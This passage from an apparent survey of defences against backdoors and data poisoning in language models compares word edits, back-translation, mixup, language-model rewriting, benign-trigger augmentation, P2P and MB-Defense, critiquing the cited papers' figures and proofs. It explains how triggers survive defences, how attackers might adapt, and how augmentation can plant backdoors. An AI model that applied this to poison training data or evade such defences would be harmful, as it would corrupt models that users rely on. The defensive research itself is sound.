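The simplest text augmentation methods work on individual words. *EDA* (2019) proposed four random edits for enlarging small datasets: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping two words and deleting words. The edits were meant to improve accuracy, not security, and they would affect an inserted trigger such as "velbrix" differently. Deletion is as likely to remove it as any other word, while swapping only moves it and insertion leaves it in place. Synonym replacement would skip it because a thesaurus has no synonym for it. A language model such as BERT can still replace it by treating it as a blank and filling in an ordinary word.

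If an edit changes each word with probability r, a trigger of k words survives intact with probability (1 − r)^k. When r is 0.5, a single word survives half the time and a three-word phrase one time in eight.

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, measured the one-word case. They poisoned BERT classifiers until a rare word produced the attacker's label almost every time, then used BERT to replace half the words in each input. The attack success rate fell to 55.5% for film reviews, 54.8% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 60.4% for spam. These rates are roughly what the formula predicts, plus some ordinary errors. Clean accuracy fell sharply on the sentence-pair task, from 84.3% to 58.9%, presumably because changing one word can reverse the right answer. Gupta and Krishna meant this method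 as a baseline that any serious defence should beat.

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) compared synonym replacement with deleting random characters and with translating text into German and back. It favoured synonym replacement because this method was fast and kept the attack success rate low.

These methods do little against a trigger made of sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) gives an example in which new words were put into the trigger structure, and a poisoned classifier still labelled "The trash is awful, and it is really terrible" as positive. A style trigger depends on both vocabulary and phrasing, so replacing words should weaken it but not reliably remove it.

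### Back-translation

Back-translation translates a text into another language and then back. A translator tends to drop or normalise a word that makes no sense, and it rewords much of the rest while keeping the meaning. Gupta and Krishna tried it with French against the same one-word trigger. In one version, they back-translated only the inputs to a classifier that had already learned the backdoor. In the other, they also replaced the training data with its back-translation before training the classifier.

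| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, inputs translated | Attack success, training data translated too | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, training data translated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 42.0% | 35.3% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 100% | 22.4% | 11.3% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Spam | 99.9% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Translating the training data helped on all three tasks. The remaining 11.3% attack success rate on sentence pairs may be mostly ordinary error, since that classifier gets about one input in six wrong anyway. On film reviews, the trigger still worked about a third of the time. The paper's description suggests that the test inputs went through the translator in both versions. If so, these figures overstate the effect of translating the training data alone.

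The poisoned examples in the table have false labels, which translation cannot correct. When translation removes the rare word, it leaves an otherwise ordinary example with a false label. These leftover examples seem to have done little harm here. Gupta and Krishna also tested an attack whose poisoned examples all had correct labels. On film reviews, that attack's success rate after translation was almost the same, at 35.2%, and clean accuracy was lower, at 87.4%. The loss of accuracy therefore probably came from the translation itself. With a model that generates text, the poisoned answers left after translation could do more harm, by acting as poison that needs no trigger.

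Sentence structure also survives round-trip translation. *IMBERT* (2023) tested this defence and two others, and all three failed against structural triggers. A faithful translation rarely needs to reorder clauses, so "If I had two eggs left, what could I bake?" will probably come back from French with the condition still at the front. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes a more direct remedy, rewriting each input as a plain subject followed by a predicate. If every sentence has the same structure, structure can no longer serve as a signal, although complicated requests would surely lose some of their meaning in that form.

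There is little evidence from larger models that write text. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), attack success rates on four open chat models were still 71% to 100% after back-translation. But the trigger was in the model's own earlier reply, so a defence that cleans the user's input had little to remove.

### Mixing and shuffling sentences

Mixup also works on text, because a classifier converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be averaged with another just as two pictures can. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) combined mixup with shuffling the words of each sentence. They averaged embeddings and labels in equal parts, so a poisoned "positive" example blended with a clean "negative" one is labelled half positive and half negative. They tested the combination against triggers based on structure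 and style.

First, however, they questioned how well those attacks worked. They gave the attackers' test sentences to classifiers trained on clean data, which had no backdoor to set off. When a style-transfer program had recast film reviews as poetry, the clean BERT model gave the attacker's label 79.45% of the time, compared with 93.35% for the poisoned one, so only 13.9 points of the apparent success came from the poison. Some of the altered sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and in others the program had changed the meaning so much that the attacker's label was correct. Programs that produce structural triggers can garble sentences just as badly, and *IMBERT* gives an example in which one turned a tweet into "when they taste something, they want url." Cheng and colleagues likewise warn that large shifts in meaning lead researchers to overestimate how well an attack works.

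Shen and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the two models:

attack success rate difference = |rate for poisoned model − rate for clean model|

Without a defence, BERT's gap for the structural trigger on film reviews was 72.7 points. Mixing embeddings reduced it to 22.1, shuffling to 22.0, and both together to 17.7. Using both also reduced the gap from 95.4 to 23.1 points on offensive tweets and from 88.1 to 27.7 on news topics. For the poetry trigger, the gap on film reviews fell from 13.9 to 1.9 points.

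These are the best results here against structural triggers, but the measure can make a defence look more effective than it is. A gap of two points means that the poisoned model behaves almost like a clean one, and the clean model still gave the attacker's label to most of the poetry. The paper's comparison with ONION, a filter that deletes improbable words, may also be unreliable. Its figures for ONION against the structural trigger match the undefended gaps to the last decimal place, so either the filter changed nothing or the paper repeated the undefended results.

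Shuffling leaves the trigger word "velbrix" in the sentence, and the image results suggest that mixing wouldn't help much either if the trigger appeared throughout a class. Back-translation has roughly the opposite strengths to shuffling and mixing.

Neither method carries over easily to a model that generates text. Averaging two labels gives a meaningful training target, but averaging two written answers, such as recipes, doesn't. A model trained on shuffled answers would learn to produce jumbled text. A developer could shuffle only the requests, at the risk of making many of them unintelligible. Style triggers remain a problem for such models, since *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) found them highly effective on seven large language models.

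### Replacing examples or adding copies

Edited text can replace the original text, as in Gupta and Krishna's translated training set, or be added to it, as in *EDA*, which generates several edited sentences for each original. This choice matters a lot when an edit is unreliable.

The table gives calculated, not experimental, figures for a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and an edit that the trigger survives 60% of the time. The calculation treats clean and poisoned examples alike.

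| What the defender does | Poisoned examples with a working trigger | Size of dataset | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Replaces each example with an edited version | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Keeps the originals and adds four edited copies of each | 340 | 50,000 | 0.68% |
| Adds four copies with an edit that always breaks the trigger | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Adding copies lowers the poison's share by about a third while more than tripling its count. In general, if n examples are poisoned, the defender adds k copies of every training example, and the trigger survives in each copy with probability s, the poisoned count becomes n(1 + ks), which can't fall below n because the originals remain. The poison's share is multiplied by (1 + ks)/(1 + k), which approaches s as k grows, whereas replacing the originals multiplies the share by s immediately.

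The experiments on dilution suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, adding copies could strengthen the attack it was meant to weaken. The copies don't contradict the poison, since those that keep the trigger also keep the attacker's answer. The other 160 lose the trigger but are still poisoned.

Replacement is better but may still be far from enough. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama, and their fitted formula gives it a success rate of about 86% in a dataset of this size, whether 100 or 60 poisoned examples remain. The rate drops below 10% only when fewer than ten remain, so the edit would have to break the trigger in more than nine out of ten examples.

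The figure of 340 probably overstates the danger, because near-copies are not independent examples. How much they count depends on how heavily the defender edits them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied this for memorisation in *Mosaic Memory*. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on books containing ten versions of a 100-token passage, then tried to tell from the model's loss which passages it had trained on. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. A passage that appeared once scored 0.59, and one repeated exactly ten times scored 0.90. Changing four tokens in each repeat lowered the score only to 0.87, but changing 32 lowered it to 0.68.

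Lightly edited copies therefore worked almost like exact repeats. This suggests that a defender who adds copies of training examples with only a word or two changed is in effect repeating any poison among the examples. However, the experiment did not involve a backdoor or compare near-copies with the same number of completely different passages.

Evidence from images also suggests that augmentation can strengthen a trigger that survives it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), augmentation made one trigger essentially useless but raised the success rate of another that could withstand the alterations. This may be because the alterations varied everything in the picture except the trigger, which left the trigger as the most reliable clue to the label. Extra copies of the poisoned pictures are a less likely explanation, because image training usually alters the pictures afresh on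 each pass, replacing the originals instead of adding to them.

The length of training also matters. Over five passes through the original data, the model trains on a working poisoned example 500 times. Replacing the examples with freshly edited versions on each pass would reduce that to about 300. One pass through the enlarged dataset gives 340, which is nearly as low, but five passes give 1,700. A developer who adds copies without shortening training therefore gives the model far more chances to learn the poisoned behaviour.

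Attackers can also use augmentation to strengthen a backdoor. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assuming a malicious developer who controls the whole training process. Tampering with a defender's own augmentation routine can plant a backdoor even when the original dataset is clean, as Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed with image models in *Augmentation Backdoors*.

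## Rewriting every example with a language model

Back-translation rewords a sentence but usually keeps its structure, and it can't correct a harmful answer. A language model can restructure a whole example, and the defender can also tell it what to remove. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data in May 2026. In their method, one model, the rewriter, writes a new version of every training example, and the defender trains a second model only on the new versions.

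### Rewriting from an instruction alone

The simplest rewriter receives an instruction and the example, and nothing else. This is closed-book rewriting, since the rewriter has only its own training to go on. Halloran and Bhatt compared three instructions, two of them from earlier work on cleaning users' prompts:

- Paraphrase asks for a paraphrase of the text and says nothing about safety.
- Dynamic prompt rewriting (DPR) asks for a version that exposes no sensitive information, prevents misuse, suits its task and fits the earlier conversation.
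- Closed-book benign rewriting, their own instruction, casts the rewriter as a safety auditor. It states that an attacker has put harmful content into the text and asks for a short, safe version, with no refusals.

Suppose a poisoned recipe begins with "velbrix" and ends by claiming that every salt except Pellow Salt is toxic. A paraphraser will probably drop "velbrix", which adds nothing to the meaning, but keep the claim in new words. The recipe is then still poisoned but no longer has a trigger. A paraphraser given a safety instruction may also cut the claim if it recognises that the claim is false. It would probably keep a friendly recommendation of Pellow Salt.

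The safety instruction may also harm clean examples. It describes every example as the work of an attacker, although hardly any would be in a realistic dataset. A rewriter that follows it closely might remove the mention of arsenic from a harmless question about a detective novel.

The rewriter also must not refuse to process harmful text. Halloran and Bhatt used NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, an open eight-billion-parameter model whose developer had suppressed its tendency to refuse.

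### Giving the rewriter safe samples

Open-book benign rewriting, the method that Halloran and Bhatt propose, keeps the safety instruction and adds samples of harmless text. It has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns the training example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A search program compares this list with those of the samples in a reference corpus and retrieves the three closest.
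3. The program puts the instruction, the three samples and the training example into the rewriter's prompt.
4. The rewriter generates a replacement of at most 256 tokens.
5. Once every example has a replacement, the defender fine-tunes the model on the replacements.

The search measures closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity(x, b) = φ(x)·φ(b) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(b)‖)

Here φ(x) is the embedding of the training example and φ(b) is the embedding of a reference sample. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The reference corpus was UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests and answers. For the poisoned recipe, the search would return recipes with ordinary salt, giving the rewriter examples without the advertisement.

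The paper does not explain what happens to the answer in each pair. It calls the rewritten text a training sample in some places and a query or prompt in others. If the rewriter cleaned only the request, the harmful answer would remain in the data.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

Halloran and Bhatt offer two theorems to show that open-book rewriting is safer than closed-book rewriting. Both treat the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M). Let c⁺ be the prompt with the retrieved samples and c⁻ the prompt without them. The first theorem is that the samples make the benign state more probable:

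p(B | c⁺) > p(B | c⁻)

The second is that they make a benign output more probable:

P(benign output | c⁺) > P(benign output | c⁻)

The proof of the first theorem uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, with b standing for the retrieved samples:

p(B | c⁺) / p(M | c⁺) = [p(b | B) / p(b | M)] × [p(B | c⁻) / p(M | c⁻)]

The first fraction on the right measures how much better the samples fit the benign state than the malicious one. Halloran and Bhatt assume it is greater than 1 because the samples come from a benign corpus, and the theorem follows from that assumption. The table uses invented values of the fraction to show how it would affect a rewriter that starts with a 60% probability of being in the benign state (odds of 1.5).

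| Retrieved samples | Value of the fraction | New odds | New probability of the benign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and relevant | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| Safe but nearly irrelevant | 1.05 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Poisoned | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |

Irrelevant samples can satisfy the theorem even if they improve results by only one percentage point. If the reference corpus is poisoned, the fraction can fall below 1, in which case the same algebra shows that open-book rewriting is worse than closed-book rewriting. Halloran and Bhatt don't describe any check that UltraFeedback is benign.

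There is also a gap in the use of Bayes' rule. The search program picks the samples because they resemble the training example x, so the fraction ought to be p(b | B, x) / p(b | M, x). For a given example and corpus, the program always returns the same three samples, whichever state the rewriter is in. An ideal reasoner who knew this would learn nothing about the rewriter's state from the samples, and the fraction would be exactly 1. Language models are not ideal reasoners and tend to imitate samples in their prompts, so the method may still work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this and it would need to be tested by experiment.

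The second proof multiplies two differences, both for a given x:

gain in P(benign output) = [P(benign output | B) − P(benign output | M)] × [p(B | c⁺) − p(B | c⁻)]

The second bracket is positive if the first theorem holds, but the paper shows only that the first bracket is not negative. If the first bracket is zero, the gain from safe samples is zero and the strict inequality fails. This could happen if a compromised rewriter inserts harmful text in either state. Such a rewriter would also be worse than any single poisoned example, because it processes the entire dataset. A later section covers poisoned generators.

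Neither theorem concerns accuracy. A rewriter that replaced every example with "Have a nice day" would always produce benign text, while discarding the original content. Benign text can also be poisoned. For example, a poisoned recipe could praise Pellow Salt without containing anything harmful.

### Results against backdoors

In the main experiment, Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four chat models on BackdoorLLM's data, once for each of its five data-poisoning attacks. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned, and they trained for five epochs. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the five attacks.

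| Defence | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Open-book | 31.2% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Closed-book | 45.9% | 50.8% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 40.2% |
| Paraphrase | 50.3% | 47.0% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 41.0% |
| DPR | 53.9% | 54.4% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 42.9% |
| CleanGen | 59.6% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 14.7% | 49.0% |

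CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, was the best of the four defences that don't involve rewriting. It narrowly beat open-book rewriting on Qwen-2.5-7B but did clearly worse on the other three models. CROW, quantization and searching for a safer sampling temperature all left average attack success rates of 67% or more.

The paper's headline improvements are relative. Its figure of 51% over existing defences is the average of four relative reductions, three of them against defences that hardly worked. Open-book rewriting lowers the average success rate by 18.3 points compared with CleanGen alone, a relative reduction of 37%, and by 9.5 points, or 24%, compared with closed-book rewriting.

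Most of the benefit came from paraphrasing alone, which lowered the average by 33.6 points. The closed-book safety instruction did less than one point better. The choice of attacks probably favoured paraphrasing, because all five triggers are inserted words or phrases.

A success rate of 30.7% is still high, but some of it may not be due to the poison. The table has no unpoisoned models for comparison, and any reply other than a refusal counts as a success, even a harmless or garbled one. Some replies may be garbled because of the training data. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that retraining all of a model's weights on the same dataset, BackdoorLLM, made it incoherent, and attributes this to the dataset's small size and uneven quality. Halloran and Bhatt trained only a small set of added weights, which may have avoided the problem.

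The reported tests include no adaptive attack. The attacker chose the triggers without knowing that a language model would rewrite the data. In the image experiments, four-way mixup did far worse once the attacker prepared for it, so the figures for rewriting could also overstate how well it protects against an attacker who expects it.

An attacker who expected rewriting would presumably prefer a cue based on the text's meaning. Two studies suggest that such cues tolerate rewording. In one, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model learned to behave badly when told to begin its reply with "it looks like a duck". It misbehaved in 17.5% of replies with that phrase, and in 23.8% with a variant about the duck quacking. The training data had no benign examples, so nothing in it taught the model to distinguish the exact phrase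 from similar ones.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined poison tied to a type of task. Across 108 poisoned models, rewording the instructions lowered the median attack success rate only from 58.9% to 46.7%. The median rose from 61% to 64% for a dialogue task and fell from 79% to 53% for writing verse. Both studies changed the wording at test time, so they are indirect evidence about rewritten training data.

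### Results against triggerless poison

Halloran and Bhatt also mixed 100 harmful examples into 4,900 harmless ones, with no trigger. They used a StrongREJECT grader to score the fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Paraphrase | DPR | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 35.1% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
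| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 43.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 41.2% | 71.5% | 34.5% |

Paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 73.3% with paraphrasing and 72.0% without it. This would be expected if paraphrasing defends mainly by breaking triggers, because there was no trigger to break here and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful example is still harmful.

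Open-book rewriting was the best defence for all four models. It lowered the average from 69.1% to 31.1%, a relative reduction of 55%. It beat closed-book rewriting by 28.7 points on average, three times its lead in the backdoor tests. The two methods use nearly the same instruction, so this gap is the paper's best evidence that the retrieved samples help. The paper didn't test randomly chosen safe samples, so it doesn't show that the samples have to be relevant. They may have helped simply by giving the rewriter harmless text to copy.

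Open-book rewriting brought some models closer to their original rate than others. Qwen-2.5-1.5B ended 3.5 points above it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B ended 31.3 points above. Fine-tuning itself may account for part of the remaining increase, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found this in *Safety Pretraining* when they trained safety-tuned models on school mathematics problems. Halloran and Bhatt don't report fine-tuning on the 4,900 harmless examples alone, which would have isolated this effect.

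The percentages may also be average StrongREJECT scores rather than success rates, because the paper does not specify a score above which a reply counts as a success.

### Running time and general capability

Rewriting took little time at this scale. With Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics processor, open-book rewriting increased the total time, including training and testing, by 38.5%, from 4.68 minutes with no defence to 6.48 minutes. The rewriting itself took 1.13 minutes, including six seconds to build the searchable index. Training also took 0.67 minutes longer, perhaps because the replacements differed in length from the originals. The total was 5.34 minutes with closed-book rewriting, 6.00 with DPR and 6.43 with paraphrasing.

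CleanGen took 33.67 minutes, nearly all of it while the model was generating replies. This work is repeated for every reply for as long as the model is in use, whereas a defender rewrites the training examples only once. At the measured speed of about 12 examples a second, rewriting a million similar examples would take one graphics processor roughly a day.

To test whether rewriting makes models less capable, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset with no planted poison. They fine-tuned each model on the original and on each rewritten version, then tested the results on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The paper reports average changes as high as 8.1 "performance points", but these figures match the average relative change in the scores, not the change in points. The table gives the change in points, calculated from the seven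 scores.

| Rewriting method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Closed-book | +0.5 | +3.8 | −0.3 | +4.9 |
| DPR | +0.3 | +2.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Paraphrase | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.3 | +2.2 |

No method did noticeable harm, and closed-book rewriting clearly improved the two larger models. The reason is uncertain, because training made 15 passes through a small dataset and the paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning. The larger models may have learned more from the rewritten data than from the original, or they may have lost less of what they already knew.

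### What a rewrite can lose

Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, so they would miss many errors in the rewritten answers. A rewriter prompted to be brief might leave the oven temperature out of a recipe, or simplify a legal answer until it was wrong. With a limit of 256 tokens, or about 200 words, longer answers must lose detail or end unfinished.

Fluent rewrites can hide changes in meaning. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about self-harm, used language models to rewrite forum posts as other kinds of text, such as messages to a counsellor, with instructions to preserve the meaning, the facts and the level of risk. Two authors reviewed 180 rewrites each and gave them average quality ratings of 4.13 to 4.41 out of 5, yet 10.1% failed to preserve how severe the situation was. Plain paraphrases may fail less often, because moving a message to a new setting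 is harder than paraphrasing it.

A developer can train a rewriter to be more faithful. *RePro* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that rephrases web pages, with one reward for quality and others for keeping the meaning, the structure and a similar length. This faithfulness is a drawback for a defender, because a rewriter strongly rewarded for keeping a page's meaning will also keep a false claim that an attacker put there.

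### Rewriting at pretraining scale

Developers already rewrite web text for pretraining, mainly to improve its quality. In WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training), a language model rephrases web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes rephrasing in the Wikipedia style as similar to aggressive filtering for quality. The same rewriting might also defend against poison without an extra processing step.

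Graf and colleagues tested how much poison remains after rewriting. They inserted four kinds of poison into web pages that had passed quality filters, split the pages into passages of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

| What they looked for after rewriting | Share of documents that still contained it |
|---|---|
| Random characters planted to teach gibberish | 1.2% |
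| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| The harmful content of that exchange | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Of the 300 documents with a harmful exchange, about 210 kept the harmful content after rewriting, but only about 20 kept the trigger, which was an artificial string. At least 190 therefore had harmful content and no trigger, like the rewritten recipe. An attacker who wanted a hidden backdoor would mostly have failed, but the model would still train on the harmful text.

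Removing a third of the company claims would probably achieve little. In the team's training runs, cutting this poison tenfold only halved the smallest model's bias. The change of format might help a little more. Only 34.3% of the documents kept the claim as a question and answer, and in the two largest models, claims planted without any such format had almost no effect after instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten pages, so the effect on behaviour is a guess. Gupta and Krishna did train small classifiers on machine-paraphrased text, and found that a direct paraphrasing model protected them less well than back-translation.

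The defence also depends on whether the rewritten pages replace the originals. According to *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), WRAP mixes its paraphrases with the original text. This helps the model's general quality but, like adding edited copies, leaves any poison in the original text in place.

Maini and colleagues used rewriting at this scale for safety. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had Llama-3.1-8B turn harmful pages into lessons, conversations and other formats that explain what is wrong with the content. The resulting corpus has 100 billion tokens. In one example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. The excerpt in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

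They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them instruction and safety tuning, fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, and tested them with harmful requests. Models trained on the raw web text complied with 38.8% of the requests. Training on only the safest pages raised the figure to 43.8%, and adding rewritten versions of the moderately harmful pages lowered it to 33.6%. Rewriting those pages therefore reduced compliance by about ten percentage points compared with deleting them, perhaps because a model trained without text on a dangerous subject does not learn how to respond to it. However, the harmful pages were ordinary web text that nobody had designed to poison a model.

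The computation needed for rewriting matters much more in pretraining. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while reading or generating a token takes about two. If the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, reading a page and writing a replacement of equal length therefore takes about two thirds as much computation as training on the page once. Maini and colleagues used a rewriter almost five times larger than their model, so rewriting a page would take about three times as much computation as training on it once.

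They saved computation by leaving pages with a score of 0 unchanged. In a defence against poisoning, this shortcut would lose rewriting's main advantage over filtering, because a page that subtly praises Boeing over Airbus would probably score 0 and reach the model as the attacker wrote it.

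## Adding triggered examples with harmless answers

Rewriting is meant to remove the poison before training. A defender can instead keep the poisoned examples and add others that pair the trigger with harmless answers, so that the trigger stops predicting the attacker's answer. In the earlier calculation, adding 750 such examples cut the poison's share of triggered examples from 100% to 25%.

This defence is difficult because the defender rarely knows the trigger. Of the four methods in this section, one takes likely triggers from published attacks, and another adds the defender's own trigger to every input. The other two plant known backdoors in the model, on the theory that removing them will also remove the unknown one.

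### Published triggers with true labels

Gao, Stokes and colleagues proposed Benign Backdoor Augmentation in *I Know Your Triggers* (2022). They argued that a trigger that reads naturally is hard to keep secret. Attackers who used sentence structure as a trigger chose from a short public list of templates, and those who used unusual synonyms found them with public tools. A defender can therefore apply the same changes to trusted examples and keep the true labels. This requires trusted, labelled data and a list of triggers that includes the attacker's.

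The team tested the method on BERT with film reviews. They treated half the reviews as trusted and poisoned up to 30% of the other half. The model trained first on the trusted reviews and their triggered copies, then on the untrusted reviews. After the first stage, before it had trained on any poisoned reviews, it gave the attacker's label to 14.9% of negative reviews with a structural trigger. These were ordinary errors on awkwardly paraphrased text.

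In the second stage, the attack success rate rose only to 33.5% when the trusted reviews and counterexamples stayed in the training data, but to 91.3% when the model trained on the untrusted reviews alone. Training on clean data before the poisoned data had likewise failed to protect Pythia in the pretraining experiments. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

The success rate also fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next when there were as many counterexamples as poisoned examples. This fits the calculation that the two answers are about equally likely in that case.

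The method doesn't work against an arbitrary inserted word, because nobody can list all the words an attacker might invent. Gao and colleagues suggested using a filter for such words. They discussed adaptive attacks without testing any, and proposed adding each new trigger pattern once it became known. Adding patterns this way was more practical in 2022, because an attacker can now ask a language model to rewrite text in almost any style.

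### Adding a safe trigger to every input

Poison-to-Poison (P2P), which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, introduced for fine-tuning, requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. It has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a benign trigger, such as a short prompt.
2. They add it to a set of examples and give those examples new labels. If the original labels are 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the new ones are 2 and 3. For generated text, they put a fixed prefix before the correct answer.
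3. They fine-tune the model on the original dataset and the new examples together.
4. Once the model is in use, they add the benign trigger to every input and convert the new labels back to the old ones.

The poisoned examples link the attacker's trigger to one of the old labels. The benign trigger should make the model choose among the new labels, which the attacker's examples never used. None of the added examples contradicts the link between the attacker's trigger and its label, so the backdoor may well still work on any input without the benign trigger.

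The new examples need to be clean. The paper describes them as text that a language model generates or the defender collects online, but its algorithm samples them from the untrusted dataset. If that sample included poisoned examples, relabelling them would copy the backdoor into the new labels. The number of new examples was 20% to 30% of the dataset's size.

Zhao and colleagues tested up to six attacks per task, usually poisoning 2% of the data. The table gives the range across attacks and two models with about eight billion parameters each.

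| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, P2P | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.3% to 100% | 0.3% to 13.8% | 94.0% to 96.2% | 95.7% to 97.0% |
| Product reviews | 96.9% to 100% | 2.7% to 19.7% | 91.2% to 93.8% | 90.7% to 92.7% |
| News topics | 92.1% to 99.1% | 0% to 2.0% | 91.3% to 92.6% | 90.2% to 92.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 85.1% to 94.3% | 0% to 0.8% | 73.2% to 77.3% | 71.5% to 77.6% |

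Ordinary mistakes probably explain a few percentage points of the remaining attack success on reviews, because a model that confuses negative with positive will sometimes give the attacker's label by accident. For summaries, the method also cut the attack success rate from 95.6% to 0.2% on one model and from 91.4% to 1.2% on another. Against structural triggers, P2P left attack success rates of 10.7% to 17.1% on reviews and 0% on news topics.

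The paper also offers a theoretical argument that the attack success rate should approach zero:

attack success rate = αε + (1 − α)β

Here α is the probability that the model gives a new label, ε is the probability that this label corresponds to the attacker's, and β is the probability of the attacker's label when the model gives an old one. If α is 0.95, ε is 0.05 and β is 1, the rate is 9.75%. The proof assumes that α approaches 1 and ε approaches 0 with enough training. These assumptions are most of what needed proving, since the attacker's trigger could still influence the model's choice among the new labels.

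None of the six attacks was designed to get around P2P. An attacker who knew the benign trigger in advance could target the new labels too, so the defender should choose the trigger after collecting the data and keep it secret.

### Merging backdoors during training

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents MB-Defense, short for "merging and breaking". It also uses the defender's own triggers, but tries to remove the attacker's backdoor from the model. The defender needs the poisoned training set and 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand.

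In the merging stage, the defender chooses four made-up triggers and pairs each with a deliberately wrong answer, a fixed string of random words. The defender adds each trigger to 1% of the training examples, and the model trains on the whole set, including the attacker's poison. Kim and Lee expect the model to learn one general response to both the attacker's triggers and the defender's.

The breaking stage trains the model to stop responding to the defender's triggers, using a different training loss:

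loss = L(f(x), y) − λR

R = log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean request x with the correct answer y. x_d is the same request with a defender's trigger added, and y_d is the string of random words. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and λ is a weight, set to 0.1. R is about −0.69 when the correct answer is far less likely than the random words, −0.31 when the two are equally likely, and −0.007 when the correct answer is five times as likely. Training therefore favours the correct answer and discourages the random words, whereas ordinary augmentation would only add x_d with the answer y.

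Kim and Lee fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers, after poisoning 20% of it. The backdoor made the model either insult the user or refuse harmless requests. They tried four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence structure, an inserted sentence and the style of text rewritten by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the replies to 218 test requests. The table averages the results over the four triggers.

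| Model and behaviour | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, clean fine-tuning | Attack success, MB-Defense | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 89.9% | 67.0% | 0.4% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 87.1% | 77.7% | 2.4% | 57.8% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, insults | 69.7% | 46.8% | 0.1% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals | 63.1% | 46.9% | 0.8% | 90.4% | 81.2% |

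These success rates are far lower than those from clean fine-tuning on the same 128 examples. The method even reduced the success of structural triggers to between 0% and 1.8%. With the same settings, it also worked when the trigger was an ordinary phrase, "As my personal assistant".

On Qwen3-8B, however, it lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 points compared with an unpoisoned model, while clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 5 or 6. The exact loss is uncertain because three of the four accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B are identical in the insult and refusal tests, which may be a copying error.

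The method is also sensitive to its settings. This table shows the attack success rate for insults on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, for different numbers of defender's triggers.

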